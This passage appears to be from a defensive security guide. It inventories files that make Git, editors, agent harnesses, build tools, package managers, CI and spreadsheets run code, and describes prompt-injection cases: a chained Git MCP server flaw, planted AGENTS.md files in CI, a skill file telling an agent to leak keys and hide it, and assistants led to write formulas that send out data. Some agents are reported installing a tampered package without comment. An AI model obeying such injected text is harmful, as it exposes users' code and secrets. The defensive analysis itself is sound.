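The line assigns the filter `lfs` to every file whose name ends in `.psd`. (Git LFS normally adds a few more attributes, which don't matter here.) It doesn't define `lfs`. The definition is in each developer's personal configuration, where the Git LFS setup command put it:

```
[filter "lfs"]
    clean = git-lfs clean -- %f
    smudge = git-lfs smudge -- %f
```

Git replaces `%f` with the path of the file.

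When a developer stages `harbour.psd`, a 200-megabyte image, Git finds the attribute, looks up `lfs` in the configuration and starts the `clean` program with the image as its input. The program saves the image in its own store and returns three lines of text: the version of the pointer format, a hash that identifies the contents, and the size in bytes. Git records only those three lines as the file's contents.

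When a colleague checks out this version, Git runs the `smudge` program and gives it the pointer. The program finds the image that matches the hash, downloads it if necessary, and returns it to Git. Git then writes the 200-megabyte image to the colleague's working folder. Neither developer needs to know that the history contains only a pointer.

The attributes file deserves less trust than the filter definition because it comes with the clone, and a stranger or an agent may have written it. The definition is not copied with the clone, so a stranger who writes `filter=lfs` can choose which files go through the user's `lfs` program, but not what that program is. If the user has defined no filter with that name, Git normally leaves the files unchanged, so a colleague without Git LFS finds a pointer where the image should be.

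This is much like the third version of the settings file in the previous section, where the project could turn on formatting but only the user could choose the formatter. Git LFS takes the same approach, accepting only a short list of keys from its own tracked settings file.

An attacker can still benefit from choosing which files a filter processes, because the filter then runs on untrusted input. GitHub's *Git clone vulnerability announced* describes a flaw that let a crafted repository run code during a clone by abusing certain filters, including the kind that Git LFS installs. It affected file systems that ignore letter case and support symbolic links, and Git 2.30.2 fixed it. So even a filter that the user installed on purpose belongs in the list of interpreters.

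### When an agent's tools can write both halves

The separation fails completely if one party can write both the attributes file and the configuration. Anthropic's reference Git server was a practical example. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for tool servers that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, and its tools let a model stage files, make commits and compare versions.

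In January 2026, Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* described three flaws in the server. One tool could create repositories in any folder. The other tools did not check that they were working in the repository the user had configured. The tool that compared versions passed an argument to Git unchecked, which let a caller overwrite files elsewhere on the machine.

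None of these tools was supposed to run programs of the model's choosing. But many setups also let the model write files, either through another MCP server or through the editor. A model that followed injected text could write a repository's configuration and then ask the Git server for an ordinary operation that made Git's filters run commands from that configuration.

Cyata sells security products for AI agents and has an interest in making such findings sound serious, but its report separates the cases fairly clearly. The Git server alone was enough to read or delete files, while running code required a second tool. Cyata also notes that some products have since restricted file writing.

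Anthropic received the first report, about unchecked paths, on 24 June 2025 and classed it as informative the next day. It reopened the case in July, after a second report that included code execution, and accepted it in September. Cyata does not say why the assessment changed. Someone who reviews the tools one at a time could easily miss what they do together, so SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) advises users to assess an agent's permissions as a whole.

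Anthropic removed the repository-creating tool in release 2025.9.25, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025). The December fixes made the server check the repository path and the arguments it passes to Git, and Cyata tells users to install release 2025.12.18 or later. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports another flaw that let the server leave its configured repository. That flaw was fixed in release 2026.10.28, so release 2025.12.18 is no longer recent enough.

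These updates repair the Git server but don't limit the file-writing tool. If that tool can still change a repository's configuration, its changes will affect any program that later runs Git there, including the user's own terminal.

### Git's safeguards and their limits

Git has several protections against hostile repositories. Each was a response to a particular problem, and none had an agent in mind.

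Since April 2022, Git has refused to work in a repository that belongs to someone else unless the user has listed it under `safe.directory`. When a user runs Git in a folder, it searches that folder and then the folders above it for repository metadata. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) explained that, before this change, another person on a shared computer could put a repository in one of those higher folders, and the user's Git would read its settings, some of which run commands.

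This check helps on shared computers, but a file's ownership doesn't reliably show who chose its contents. Files from an unpacked archive normally belong to the person who unpacked it, and files that an agent creates under the user's account belong to the user, so the check accepts both.

Another setting concerns bare repositories, which consist of metadata without working files and are common on servers. A bare repository can be stored inside a project as a folder of ordinary tracked files. Cloning the project then delivers somebody else's configuration and hooks after all, and Git may act on them when a user runs a command in that folder. Git recognises such a folder by its contents, so a path rule that protects only the name `.git` does not cover it.

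Git's `safe.bareRepository` setting has two values, documented in *safe.adoc*. The default, `all`, lets Git work with any bare repository it finds, while `explicit` limits it to those the user names on the command line or in an environment variable. According to the note accompanying the change to Git's *setup.c*, neither value was a good default, because `all` protects nobody and `explicit` is impractical for people who use bare repositories. An alternative suggested in the note was to block only bare repositories embedded in another repository, but these are hard to detect reliably.

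The default will probably change soon. *safe.bareRepository* (Schindelin, 2026) proposed `explicit` as the default for Git 3.0, partly because merely entering such a folder can be dangerous if the command prompt runs Git in the background. The developers had already rewritten tests that relied on the old default, according to Git's notes for version 2.55. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) reported that by December 2026 Git was previewing version 2.98, the third-last release before 3.0. Until the default changes, users who don't need bare repositories can choose `explicit` in their personal configuration. However, `explicit` has no effect on the hooks and settings in a repository's normal `.git` folder, where an agent would usually find them.

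Both protections would fail if a repository's own configuration could switch them off. Git therefore reads `safe.directory` and `safe.bareRepository` only from *protected configuration*, which Git's *Documentation* defines as the machine-wide settings, the user's personal settings and those given on the command line. The reasoning is that an attacker who controls any of these can already do plenty of damage without Git, whereas a repository's own settings are relatively easy for an attacker to supply.

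Git requires protected configuration for only a few settings. A repository can still supply hooks, filters, comparison programs and most other settings that specify a program to run, and these normally override the user's own.

Nieder suggested in 2017 that Git should accept only a list of safe settings from a repository and ignore the rest. Nieder's example was perf, a Linux tool for measuring performance, which used to read settings from whatever folder it was started in and now reads them only from the user's home folder and a system folder. King agreed that a list of safe settings is obviously better than a list of dangerous ones, but warned that disabling features by default would affect a lot of people.

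Eight years later, in another list discussion, the Git developer brian m. carlson still wanted an option that would let users tell Git, "Never honour local config to execute code", with exceptions for chosen repositories. This would follow almost exactly the rule that language-theoretic security recommends, and the exceptions would address much of King's concern. No such option appears in the 2.55 notes or in Nesbitt's summary of the 2.98 preview. The preview does add a manual page on which security boundaries Git enforces and which remain the user's responsibility.

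Host tools can also ignore particular settings. Nesbitt reports that GitHub Desktop 3.7.1 now uses Git's built-in comparison in two views even when the configuration names an external program. But each tool's developers have to make that decision separately for each setting.

### Listing the active settings

Git can print every setting it has read, with the file each one came from:

```
git --no-pager config --list --show-scope --show-origin
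```

The `--no-pager` option is important because Git otherwise sends a long list to a pager, a program for scrolling through text, and a setting can determine which program Git uses. If a folder comes from an untrusted source, it's better to read the configuration file in a plain text viewer and not run Git at all.

For an imaginary user called Ana, part of the list might be:

```
global  file:/home/ana/.gitconfig  core.editor=nano
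global  file:/home/ana/.gitconfig  filter.lfs.clean=git-lfs clean -- %f
local   file:.git/config           core.bare=false
local   file:.git/config           core.editor=tools/neatedit
```

The scope `global` means Ana's personal configuration, and `local` means this repository's. Two lines set the editor, and the later one takes effect. The last line deserves attention because it comes from the repository's own configuration and names a program inside the workspace. Even if Ana added the line herself and the program is harmless today, an agent that can write to `tools` can replace the program without changing any setting. The same risk would exist if the value were in Ana's personal configuration.

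These are the main settings to look for, with an asterisk for any name:

| Purpose | Settings |
|---|---|
| Hooks | `core.hooksPath`, `hook.*.command` |
| Filters | `filter.*.clean`, `filter.*.smudge`, `filter.*.process` |
| Comparing and merging files | `diff.external`, `diff.*.command`, `diff.*.textconv`, `merge.*.driver` |
| Detecting changed files | `core.fsmonitor` |
| Editing and displaying text | `core.editor`, `sequence.editor`, `core.pager`, `pager.*` |
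| Connecting and signing | `core.sshCommand`, `credential.helper`, `gpg.program` |
| Shortcuts for shell commands | `alias.*`, if the value starts with an exclamation mark |
| Reading further configuration files | `include.path`, `includeIf.*.path` |

King's warning applies to this table, which is certainly incomplete, so starting from what should be in the configuration is more reliable. A fresh clone's local configuration contains little more than a few technical values about the file system, the address of the server and the names of the branches it follows. Anyone checking a repository can make a fresh clone, compare the two configurations and ask for an explanation of every extra line.

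The list leaves out scripts in the `hooks` folder, or in the folder that `core.hooksPath` names, so somebody has to check there too. Any file there without the ending `.sample` may be active. The list also leaves out environment variables, which can set Git's editor, its comparison program and the program it uses to connect. For hooks defined in configuration, `git hook list` with an event name, as in `git hook list pre-commit`, shows each hook for that event and its scope.

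To check an agent's work, the user can save the list and a copy of the `hooks` folder before the session, somewhere the agent can't write. Afterwards, the user can compare them with the current versions from outside the workspace. This has to happen before the next ordinary Git command and before the editor reopens the folder.

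## Finding the commands in editor, agent, build and install files

Programs other than Git also run commands from files in an ordinary project folder. For each such file, the inventory has to record which program runs the commands, what triggers it, whether it asks for confirmation first, and whose permissions it has. Those permissions depend on who starts the program, so the sandbox limits a build that the agent starts but not one that the user starts.

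### Editor tasks and settings

Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, reads a project's tasks from a file in the `.vscode` folder. A task is a named command, such as one that compiles the program. Projects usually track this file, so everyone who clones the project gets the same tasks. A task can start automatically when someone opens the project folder. Since VS Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) release, the editor leaves these automatic tasks off unless users enable them in their own settings.

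Attackers have used VS Code tasks. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) mentions a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a project, and VS Code then ran a task from it. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a similar task file, presented as part of a coding challenge. It reached the malware-scanning service VirusTotal in March 2026, and none of the security engines there flagged it for several days.

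Settings files can also start programs. Some settings contain the path of a program, such as a linter, which checks code for mistakes, and an extension runs that program when the user opens or saves a file. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) describes how ESLint, a popular linter, ran as soon as the workspace loaded. VS Code then had a separate warning for each such danger, but it now asks once whether the user trusts an unfamiliar folder. According to the *Workspace Trust* documentation, the editor disables or limits tasks, debugging, terminals, extensions, agents and the settings that name programs until the user trusts the folder.

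This question protects a user who opens a stranger's project, but it does little about files that an agent writes. VS Code doesn't run its agents in an untrusted folder, so the user has already trusted the folder before one of them writes there. That trust covers the folder and its subfolders, including files created later.

Other editors have the same kinds of file. In Zed, a project's settings could start tool servers and language servers (helper programs that analyse code for the editor) before the user had a chance to review them. Swanson (2025) announced in *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default* that Zed would ignore those settings until the user trusts the project.

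### Agent settings

Claude Code and Codex can both read hooks, which are settings that run commands, from a project's files. In the earlier Claude Code flaw, one of these hooks ran before the user had consented. Codex now requires a second decision for hooks. According to Datadog Security Labs, it hashes each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition. The hash doesn't cover the script that the definition names, so an agent that can edit the script can change what an approved hook does.

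Datadog then looked for ways to start a program from a trusted project without declaring a hook, and found one in each product. Codex starts a local tool server named in the project's configuration as soon as the project opens, even if the model never uses it. In Claude Code, Datadog used the project's environment settings, which are values that programs inherit when they start. Its main point is that a list of dangerous environment values will always be incomplete, because any program can give its own meaning to a value. Jeff King gave much the same warning about Git's settings. Datadog sells monitoring for coding agents, but its main point doesn't depend on that product.

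An attack can also move from one kind of file to another. Datadog cites three malicious npm packages that added hooks to Claude Code's settings. The hooks then ran whenever somebody reopened the affected project. Deleting such a package would not necessarily delete the hook.

Some agent settings are dangerous even though they don't start a program. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two settings files that made Claude Code send its requests to a third party's server instead of Anthropic's. The server's operator could read the prompts and source code, and possibly send back malicious instructions. The inventory should therefore include fields that choose where an agent sends its data.

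### Language environments that the editor discovers

A Python virtual environment is a folder, often inside the project and named `.venv`, that contains the project's packages and provides its own Python interpreter. An editor needs to know which environments exist and which version of Python each one uses, and it can find out the version by running the interpreter. The user sees only a version number in a corner of the window, but the editor has run a program from the workspace that an agent with write access could have replaced.

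Developers usually tell Git to ignore these environments because anyone can recreate them. A review of the agent's changes in Git therefore won't show a replaced interpreter.

Even the genuine Python interpreter may run more code than the user expects, because it executes certain startup files that packages can install in an environment. *Idea*, a proposal on Python's discussion forum, suggests that installers should refuse these files by default, or at least warn about them, unless someone has approved the package.

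Some shells also run code from a folder when the user enters that folder, so VS Code blocks terminals in untrusted folders. The version manager mise, which selects the language version for each project, prompts the user before using a project file that defines hooks, tasks or environment values.

### Build and test files

Build files are closer to ordinary programs, and people expect a build to run something, though perhaps not so early. *Install script allowlists* (2026), a survey of package managers and build tools, notes that Gradle, a build tool for Java, executes a project's build files before it compiles any source code. Cargo, the build tool for Rust, runs each package's build script and macros (code that generates other code) during compilation. A project can switch off its own build script but not those of the packages it depends on. Compiling a stranger's Rust program is therefore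 not a safe way to inspect it, even if you never run the compiled program.

A build can also start without a command from the user. By default, the language server rust-analyzer starts Cargo when the user opens a Rust project or saves a file. Test tools also load files automatically; the Python test runner pytest, for example, executes any `conftest.py` it finds beside the tests. None of these tools asks for approval, because their designers assume anyone who starts a build or a test trusts the project.

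A few build tools limit what build files can do. Bazel's build files use Starlark, a cut-down version of Python without recursion, access to the clock, or undeclared use of files and the network. This follows the LangSec principle of choosing the weakest language that can do the job. Bazel still allows shell commands through special rules, so its build files belong in the inventory too. Swift's package manager evaluates package files in a sandbox with no network access. Go compiles downloaded packages but doesn't run their code until somebody runs the program or its tests.

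### Test data that became code in XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools and a library that most Linux distributions include. Its tests need damaged and unusual compressed files, which look like random data to anyone browsing the project. In early 2024, a maintainer known as Jia Tan added test files with a program hidden inside. The release archives contained a build script that was missing from the Git repository. On certain Linux systems, this script put the hidden program into the library. Some distributions' SSH servers, which handle remote logins, loaded the library, so the attacker could have run commands on those machines.

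Jia Tan had contributed to the project since 2021 and had gradually taken over work from its original maintainer, Lasse Collin. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, discovered the attack while measuring performance. SSH logins on a Debian test system were using a surprising amount of processor time and took about half a second longer than before. Freund also remembered odd errors from a memory-checking tool some weeks earlier. He traced the problem to the library and described it on the oss-security mailing list on 29 March 2024. The affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, had mostly reached test and fast-moving distributions.

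Those distributions withdrew or replaced the affected versions, and Collin removed the malicious code in version 5.6.2. Arch Linux built its replacement package from the Git repository instead of the release archive. Distributions had been linking an extra library into OpenSSH, the most common SSH server, so that it could report to the Linux service manager, and that library loaded the one from XZ Utils. The OpenSSH developers added their own code for this reporting.

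No list of dangerous file names or formats would have included those test files. They became code because a build script used them. Anyone who built from the Git repository got the same files but not the script, so the files did nothing. If an agent can write both a project's build files and its test data, a path rule that treats the data folder as harmless gives little protection.

### Package install scripts

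An install script is a command that a package supplies for the package manager to run during installation, for example to compile a part written in C. In npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, these scripts long ran automatically with the user's full rights. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites earlier findings that only 2.2% of npm packages declare install scripts, but that installing an average package means implicitly trusting 79 others. A developer who installs one package may therefore run scripts from people they have never heard of.

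npm changed its default in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm 12 skips the install scripts of dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them. npm records the approvals in the project's `package.json` file, normally for one version of a package at a time, so a new version needs a new approval.

A series of attacks prompted the change. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* blames install scripts for the Shai-Hulud worms, which stole developers' credentials and spread through the packages those developers published. Semgrep, which sells security tools, thinks there would probably have been fewer worms if npm had acted after the first attacks. Nobody can test that claim, and attackers might have moved to another trigger, but the old default made such attacks easier.

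The other JavaScript package managers had already made similar changes:

- pnpm has blocked dependencies' install scripts since January 2025. Since version 11, in April 2026, it has also stopped an installation with an error if a script is neither approved nor denied. By default, as Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, explains, it also waits a day before using a newly published version.
- Yarn turned install scripts off by default in version 4.14, in April 2026.
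- Bun's *Lifecycle scripts* documentation describes an allow-list. Bun includes a default list of well-known packages, so some scripts run without the user's approval.
- Deno runs the install scripts of npm packages only when somebody has approved them.

Outside JavaScript, defaults vary a lot. Python's pip doesn't run a package's code when it installs a wheel, which is a ready-built package. When it installs a source package, the package's build code runs with the user's permissions, as *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook explains. Pip accepts source packages by default, but users can tell it to refuse them. *Install script allowlists* points to a 2012 pip issue titled "pip should not execute arbitrary code from the Internet".

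The same survey found no approval list in RubyGems, which runs code from packages that need compiling. PHP's Composer ignores dependencies' scripts but lets approved plugins run. Maven and Gradle download Java packages without running them, although build plugins run later. System package managers such as apt run install scripts as the administrator and rely on the signed archive to keep bad packages out.

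Blocking install scripts removes only one way for code to run. According to blog.stephane-robert.info, npm 12 still runs the project's own scripts. Code in a package also runs when the program or its tests first load it, and attackers used this route when they compromised the Python package lightning. The list of approved scripts is in `package.json`, which is in the workspace, so an agent that can edit the file can approve a script. A sandbox should therefore treat a change to the list as a request to run a program.

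An agent's judgement is a poor substitute for a safe default. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested agents on projects whose setup led to a tampered package from an untrusted source. In the npm and Cargo tests, Anthropic's Opus refused to install the package when the source was an external website. When the source was on the same machine, Opus installed the package and reported the problem afterwards, which is too late if the code has already run. Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 installed it without comment in both cases. npm 12 would skip an unapproved script regardless of the model's judgement, but Cargo has no such protection.

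### Continuous-integration workflows

A continuous-integration (CI) service builds and tests a project when somebody pushes or proposes a change. The project's workflow files, stored in `.github/workflows` on GitHub, list the commands to run. The commands run on the service's machine, usually without further approval when a project member pushes the change. Running them there protects the user's own computer, but a workflow may have credentials that let it change the repository or publish a release. An agent restricted to a sandbox can therefore write a file whose commands run on a different machine, with rights the agent never had.

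Some workflows start another agent. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found roughly 30,300 public workflow files that mention Anthropic's Claude Code Action, about 2,200 that mention OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that mention Google's. The paper tested agents from four providers in real GitHub workflows, where an outsider's proposed change started the agent without a maintainer's approval. At least one serious attack succeeded against each provider. In the most serious cases, the proposed change contained an instruction file, which the agent loaded as trusted guidance for reviewing that change.

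### Instruction files such as AGENTS.md

`AGENTS.md` is a plain-text file that gives coding agents advice about a project, such as how to run the tests and which style to follow. Claude Code's version is `CLAUDE.md`, and Google's Gemini uses `GEMINI.md`. The harness puts the text of these files in the model's context, and the model usually follows it, though no program executes it.

The best argument for counting instruction files as code is that the harness loads them automatically because of their names, and the model gives them more authority than ordinary text. Isbarov and colleagues note that leading models increasingly resist malicious instructions in the description of a proposed change, but that instruction files avoid this resistance because they arrive as trusted configuration. They also cite a 2025 study in which planted rule files caused two coding assistants to run malicious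 commands in up to 84% of attempts. Current models may do better, though the GitInject results suggest that the problem remains.

Scanners don't help much either. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a skill file (a set of reusable instructions) that told an agent to send out secret keys as "maintenance" and not to tell the user. The file had been active for nearly two months without a single detection. They recommend that organisations put such files through automated peer review before a project accepts them, and treat them as strictly as compiled malware.

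One argument against counting instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` as code is that a model may misunderstand or refuse an instruction, whereas a build tool reliably does what its file specifies. The instructions also have no formal grammar, so nobody can write a recogniser for the harmless ones. And if `AGENTS.md` is code because a model may follow it, then so are the README, the comments in the source code and every web page that the agent reads. A list that broad wouldn't help a sandbox builder decide what to protect.

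An instruction file also gives a sandboxed agent no new rights, whereas a hook in a settings file may run outside the sandbox.

The argument for including instruction files in the inventory is stronger, because agents load them automatically, unlike the README, and so the files have a short list of names that a path rule can cover. The agent that reads a file next may also have more rights than the one that wrote it, for example in a CI workflow. It makes sense to protect these files and review changes to them in the same way as build files. But a review can't establish that the text is safe, so the reading agent still needs its own limits.

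### The inventory in one table

The table shows typical behaviour in late 2026. "Whoever starts it" means the program runs inside the sandbox if the agent starts it there, and with the user's full rights if the user or editor starts it.

| Family | Example | What obeys it | Trigger | Does it ask first? | Whose rights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor tasks | `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code | Running a task, or opening the folder if the user allows automatic tasks | Once per folder | The user's |
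| Editor settings that name programs | `.vscode/settings.json`, `.zed/settings.json` | The editor and its extensions | Opening or saving a file | Once per folder | The user's |
| Agent hooks | `.claude/settings.json` | The harness | Starting a session or using a tool | Once per folder; Codex also asks about each hook | Usually the user's |
| Tool servers | `.mcp.json`, `.codex/config.toml` | The harness | Starting a session | Once per folder; some products also ask about each server | Usually the user's |
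| Language environments | `.venv` | The editor's language extension | Opening a project or source file | Usually once per folder | The user's |
| Terminal and version-manager files | `mise.toml` | The shell or version manager | Entering the folder | mise asks about each file; other tools vary | Whoever starts it |
| Build files | `Makefile`, `build.gradle`, `build.rs` | The build tool | Building; sometimes opening or saving | No | Whoever starts it |
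| Test files | `conftest.py` | The test runner | Testing | No | Whoever starts it |
| A dependency's install scripts | The package's own `package.json` | The package manager | Installing | Main JavaScript tools require approval, with some exceptions; many others don't | Whoever starts it; the administrator for system packages |
| The project's own install scripts | The project's `package.json` | The package manager | Installing | Usually no | Whoever starts it |
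| CI workflows | `.github/workflows/` | The CI service | Pushing or proposing a change | Usually not for members | The CI job's, including its credentials |
| Instruction files | `AGENTS.md` | The model, not a program | Starting a session | Sometimes once per folder | The agent's |

Most of these files have fixed names or locations, so a sandbox can make them read-only with a path rule. Sometimes a file's name alone is enough to make a tool run a program. Before version 12, npm started a build for any package with a file named `binding.gyp`, even if the package declared no install script (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026).

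Tools recognise other files by their content. Linux and macOS read the first line of an executable script to choose its interpreter, so the script can have any name. Editors can recognise a Python environment by the files inside it, just as Git recognises a bare repository, so a path rule for `.venv` won't protect an environment with a different name. The sandbox would have to look for the same signs as the editor, and still match it after each update.

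Some files become executable only because another file refers to them, as with the XZ test files and any script named in a task or hook. The inventory has to include every file reached by following these references. Protecting only the current target is not enough, because an agent that can change the file containing the reference can choose a new target.

### Keeping the inventory current

An inventory like this goes out of date quickly. *Install script allowlists*, published in June 2026, correctly described npm as still running install scripts and only warning about them. npm 12 changed that behavior about a month later, which made projects safer. But a new editor extension or coding agent can just as easily add a file that starts programs, and no existing path rule will cover it.

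Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the inventory. That person should check the affected rows whenever the team adds or upgrades a tool, and set a review date for the rest, since many tools update themselves. Reading the manuals will miss some cases, so it also helps to open, build and test the project on a disposable machine without credentials, record every program that starts, and add a row for any that the inventory doesn't explain. Datadog recommends watching for coding agents that start programs from inside the workspace, and the same method works for editors.

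## Finding the programs in office documents

Agents that do finance or administrative work also handle files that contain programs. The office suite that opens these files has two interpreters, one that runs macros and one that calculates formulas. Many people know that macros can be dangerous, but few think of formulas as programs.

### Macros and their defaults

People usually write Microsoft Office macros in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). A macro might, for example, fill in a monthly report and email it to the accounts department. It may run when the user clicks a button or as soon as the document opens. It can also change files outside the document and start other programs, with the user's full rights.

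In 1995, the Concept virus spread through Word documents, although many people had thought only programs could spread viruses. It copied itself into the template Word uses for new documents, so documents the user saved later carried it too. In 1999, the Melissa virus emailed itself to the first 50 entries in the victim's address book, and some companies had to shut down their mail servers.

Office later disabled macros when it opened a document and displayed a warning with an "Enable content" button. Attackers then only had to persuade people to click the button. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* describes Word files that installed the Emotet malware this way.

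In 2022, Microsoft removed the button for running macros in Office files from the internet. Office now blocks these macros and shows a warning with only a link to more information. The change appeared in a preview version in April, but Microsoft then paused the release and restarted it on 27 July, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* reported. The block applies only to Office on Windows.

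### How Windows marks a file's origin

Office recognises a file from the internet by its Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to browser downloads and email attachments. The label contains a number for the zone the file came from. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office blocks macros by default in files from zone 3, the internet. The block doesn't apply to files from zone 2, which contains sites the user or an administrator has chosen to trust.

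Office still allows macros in a marked file if the file is in a folder designated as a trusted location, if a trusted publisher signed the macros, or if the user enabled that file's content before the 2022 change. A user can also remove the mark in the file's properties.

A file can also easily lose the mark or never get it. The mark works only on disks that use the NTFS file system, so a copy saved to a memory stick with the older FAT32 format doesn't keep it. OneDrive's sync program doesn't add the mark to files it downloads.

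A document that an agent creates on the user's computer normally has no mark either, because nobody downloaded it. Office then uses its older default, which turns macros off but offers the "Enable content" button. The 2022 block, which helps with documents from strangers, therefore does little when the user opens one the agent created.

An administrator can close this gap with a policy that also covers unmarked files. For people who don't need macros, Microsoft recommends disabling all macros without a notification, which also removes the button. For everyone else, it recommends allowing only macros signed by a trusted publisher. The agent's workspace should never be a trusted location, because Office would then run macros in the agent's files without a prompt.

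Programs that control Office from outside also can't access macro code unless the user allows it, which makes it harder for a macro virus to copy itself. This restriction doesn't apply to an agent that builds a document file without using Office.

### Formulas as programs

A workbook without macros can still contain thousands of formulas, and blocking macros does not stop them from running. Excel recalculates a formula when the cells it depends on change, so editing one number may trigger calculations on several sheets. Most formulas only do arithmetic or look up values, but some contact a server, for example to fetch a share price, and the request can carry data from the workbook.

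The formula language has also become much more powerful. In December 2020, Microsoft announced LAMBDA, which lets users define their own functions as formulas. For example, a user could define PYTHAGORAS to calculate the longest side of a right-angled triangle, so that `PYTHAGORAS(3,4)` returns 5. These functions can call themselves, which makes the language Turing-complete, as Microsoft Research pointed out. An earlier Turing machine built in a worksheet needed a new row for each step, so it had to stop at the last row.

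Rice's theorem implies that no checker can always predict what such a formula will do. This matters less for security than it might seem, because a checker can look for risky functions by name without predicting the formula's result. A formula that can only calculate will at worst give a wrong result or keep the computer busy, but even a very short formula can leak data if it contains a function that contacts a server. The checker also has to look inside any functions that the workbook defines, because a function with a harmless name may call one that contacts a server.

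Some functions turn text into part of a formula. `INDIRECT("A9" & "9")` joins two pieces of text and returns a reference to cell A99. If the text comes from another cell, whoever fills in that cell chooses what the formula reads.

Checking formulas also requires knowing exactly what they mean. When Microsoft Research wrote its own formula evaluator, the only precise description of Excel's behaviour was the source code, so the researchers had to run experiments and consult Excel's engineers. An outside developer has less help, so a checker should accept only a small set of formulas whose behaviour is well understood.

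### The same characters as text and as a formula

Suppose Ana has a list of boats. She sets the format of cell A2 to text, leaves B2 in the ordinary format, and types `=C2*2` into both. With a length of 10 in C2, the sheet looks like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Note | Double | Length |
| **2** | `=C2*2` | 20 | 10 |

Excel treats the characters in A2 as text and those in B2 as a formula. If Ana changes the length to 15, B2 changes to 30 and A2 stays the same.

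She changes it back to 10 and saves the sheet as a CSV file, a plain-text format that separates values with commas:

```
Note,Double,Length
=C2*2,20,10
```

The file contains the result from B2 but not its formula, and it does not record that A2 was text. When Ana reopens the file in Excel, Excel treats A2 as a formula because it begins with an equals sign. A2 now shows 20 and will change with the length, while B2 is a fixed number.

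Saving a workbook as CSV removes macros, formatting, charts and every sheet but one. Any text remains, and a spreadsheet program may later treat it as a formula, or a language model may follow it as an instruction. A text editor would show the same file without calculating any formulas. Ana could have kept her note as text by using Excel's import feature and setting that column's type to text.

### Spreadsheet assistants that sent data out

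Several companies now sell assistants that work inside a spreadsheet, mostly writing formulas and editing cells. Claude for Excel can open workbooks that contain macros but has no macro features of its own, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*. OpenAI's assistant may not fully support macros either, according to the company's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*.

When one of these assistants inserts a formula into an open spreadsheet, the spreadsheet program calculates it immediately. Codex can now also edit open Excel workbooks through OpenAI's add-in, and Excel is a host tool that the Codex sandbox doesn't cover.

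PromptArmor, a company that monitors the security of AI products, reported two cases in which an assistant wrote a formula that sent data out. In the first case, from November 2025, text hidden in imported data led Claude for Excel to insert a formula that sent confidential figures to an outside server. Claude asked for permission, but the request did not show the formula, so the user had no good way to judge it. Excel's own warning about external connections did not appear because the user had created the workbook locally. PromptArmor's *CellShock* lists at least four other situations in which the warning does not appear.

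Anthropic added a warning that shows the full formula when the formula could contact a server. It also changed the default model to Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted such instructions better. PromptArmor retested the product within a week and found that the warning didn't always appear. It suspected that a language model was deciding when to show the warning. Ordinary code that checks function names would be more dependable.

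In October 2025, Anthropic advised users to use Claude for Excel only with trusted spreadsheets. This advice excludes downloaded templates, suppliers' files and imported data, which would rule out much ordinary office work.

The second case was Sheets AI, a spreadsheet product from the finance company Ramp. It could insert this kind of formula without asking. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* gives 19 February 2026 as the date of the first report. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and blamed the delay on a change in its disclosure programme. Two days later, it wrote that the issue "was resolved earlier today" but did not describe the fix.

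Microsoft fixed a different kind of leak with a security update in March 2026. A flaw in Excel could have made Copilot's agent mode send data out without a click from the user, according to Microsoft's advisory (2026). The cause was a cross-site scripting error, in which a program puts untrusted input into a web page without making it harmless first. A check on formulas would probably have missed this error. Microsoft knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

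PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* also came out before there was a fix. It appeared on 27 May 2026, 19 days after the company first contacted OpenAI and received an automated reply.

PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, argues in *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* that the attacks are the same class of risk as macros but can do more widespread damage, because anyone who can edit a cell can supply the text. The company is right that macro controls don't help, since the dangerous content is only text. But a macro can usually do more harm to the computer than an assistant that only edits cells, and the assistant's developer can choose which formulas it may write.

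### Choosing what the agent may produce

Someone who deploys an agent for office documents has four main ways to limit what it produces:

| Choice | What the user loses | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Write values only | Totals no longer update, and nobody can see how the agent calculated them | An outdated total looks the same as a current one |
| Allow a list of functions | Live data and any function not yet on the list | If the list is too strict, the agent reports a refused formula; if it is too loose, data may leave with no visible sign |
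| Convert to a format without macros | Buttons and automation; with CSV, also formulas and formatting | A button does nothing, a product code loses its leading zeros, or text becomes a formula |
| Open the result in a restricted view | Editing, and sometimes the results of formulas | The user leaves the view out of habit, and the file's active content can then run |

Writing only values gives the strongest protection against formulas. Excel's current file format stores a formula separately from its result, so ordinary code can check that no cell contains one. Formulas can also occur outside cells, for example in formatting rules, so copying the values into a new workbook is safer than cleaning the old one. Fixed values also remain usable when a function is removed. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) told users to convert the function's results to static values before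 Microsoft switched it off in September.

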